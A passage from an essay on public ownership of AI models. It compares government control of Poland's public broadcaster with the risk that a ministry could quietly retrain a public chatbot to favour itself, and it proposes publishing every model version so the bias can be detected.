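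A more serious objection to public ownership is that a government that owns an AI model may also command the police and the army. Public ownership protects citizens from a company but could give a ruler more power over them. In Poland, a law that took effect in 2016 let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television, and the broadcaster's news soon favoured the governing party. Voters removed that party in 2023, and the next government replaced the managers within weeks, using methods that its opponents called illegal.

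Polish viewers could at least see what was happening on the evening news. If a ministry retrained a public chatbot to favour the government, the bias would be harder to notice, because each user would see only a few of its answers. Publishing every version would let researchers in other countries compare the new model with the old one, and users who distrusted the change could keep running the old version.
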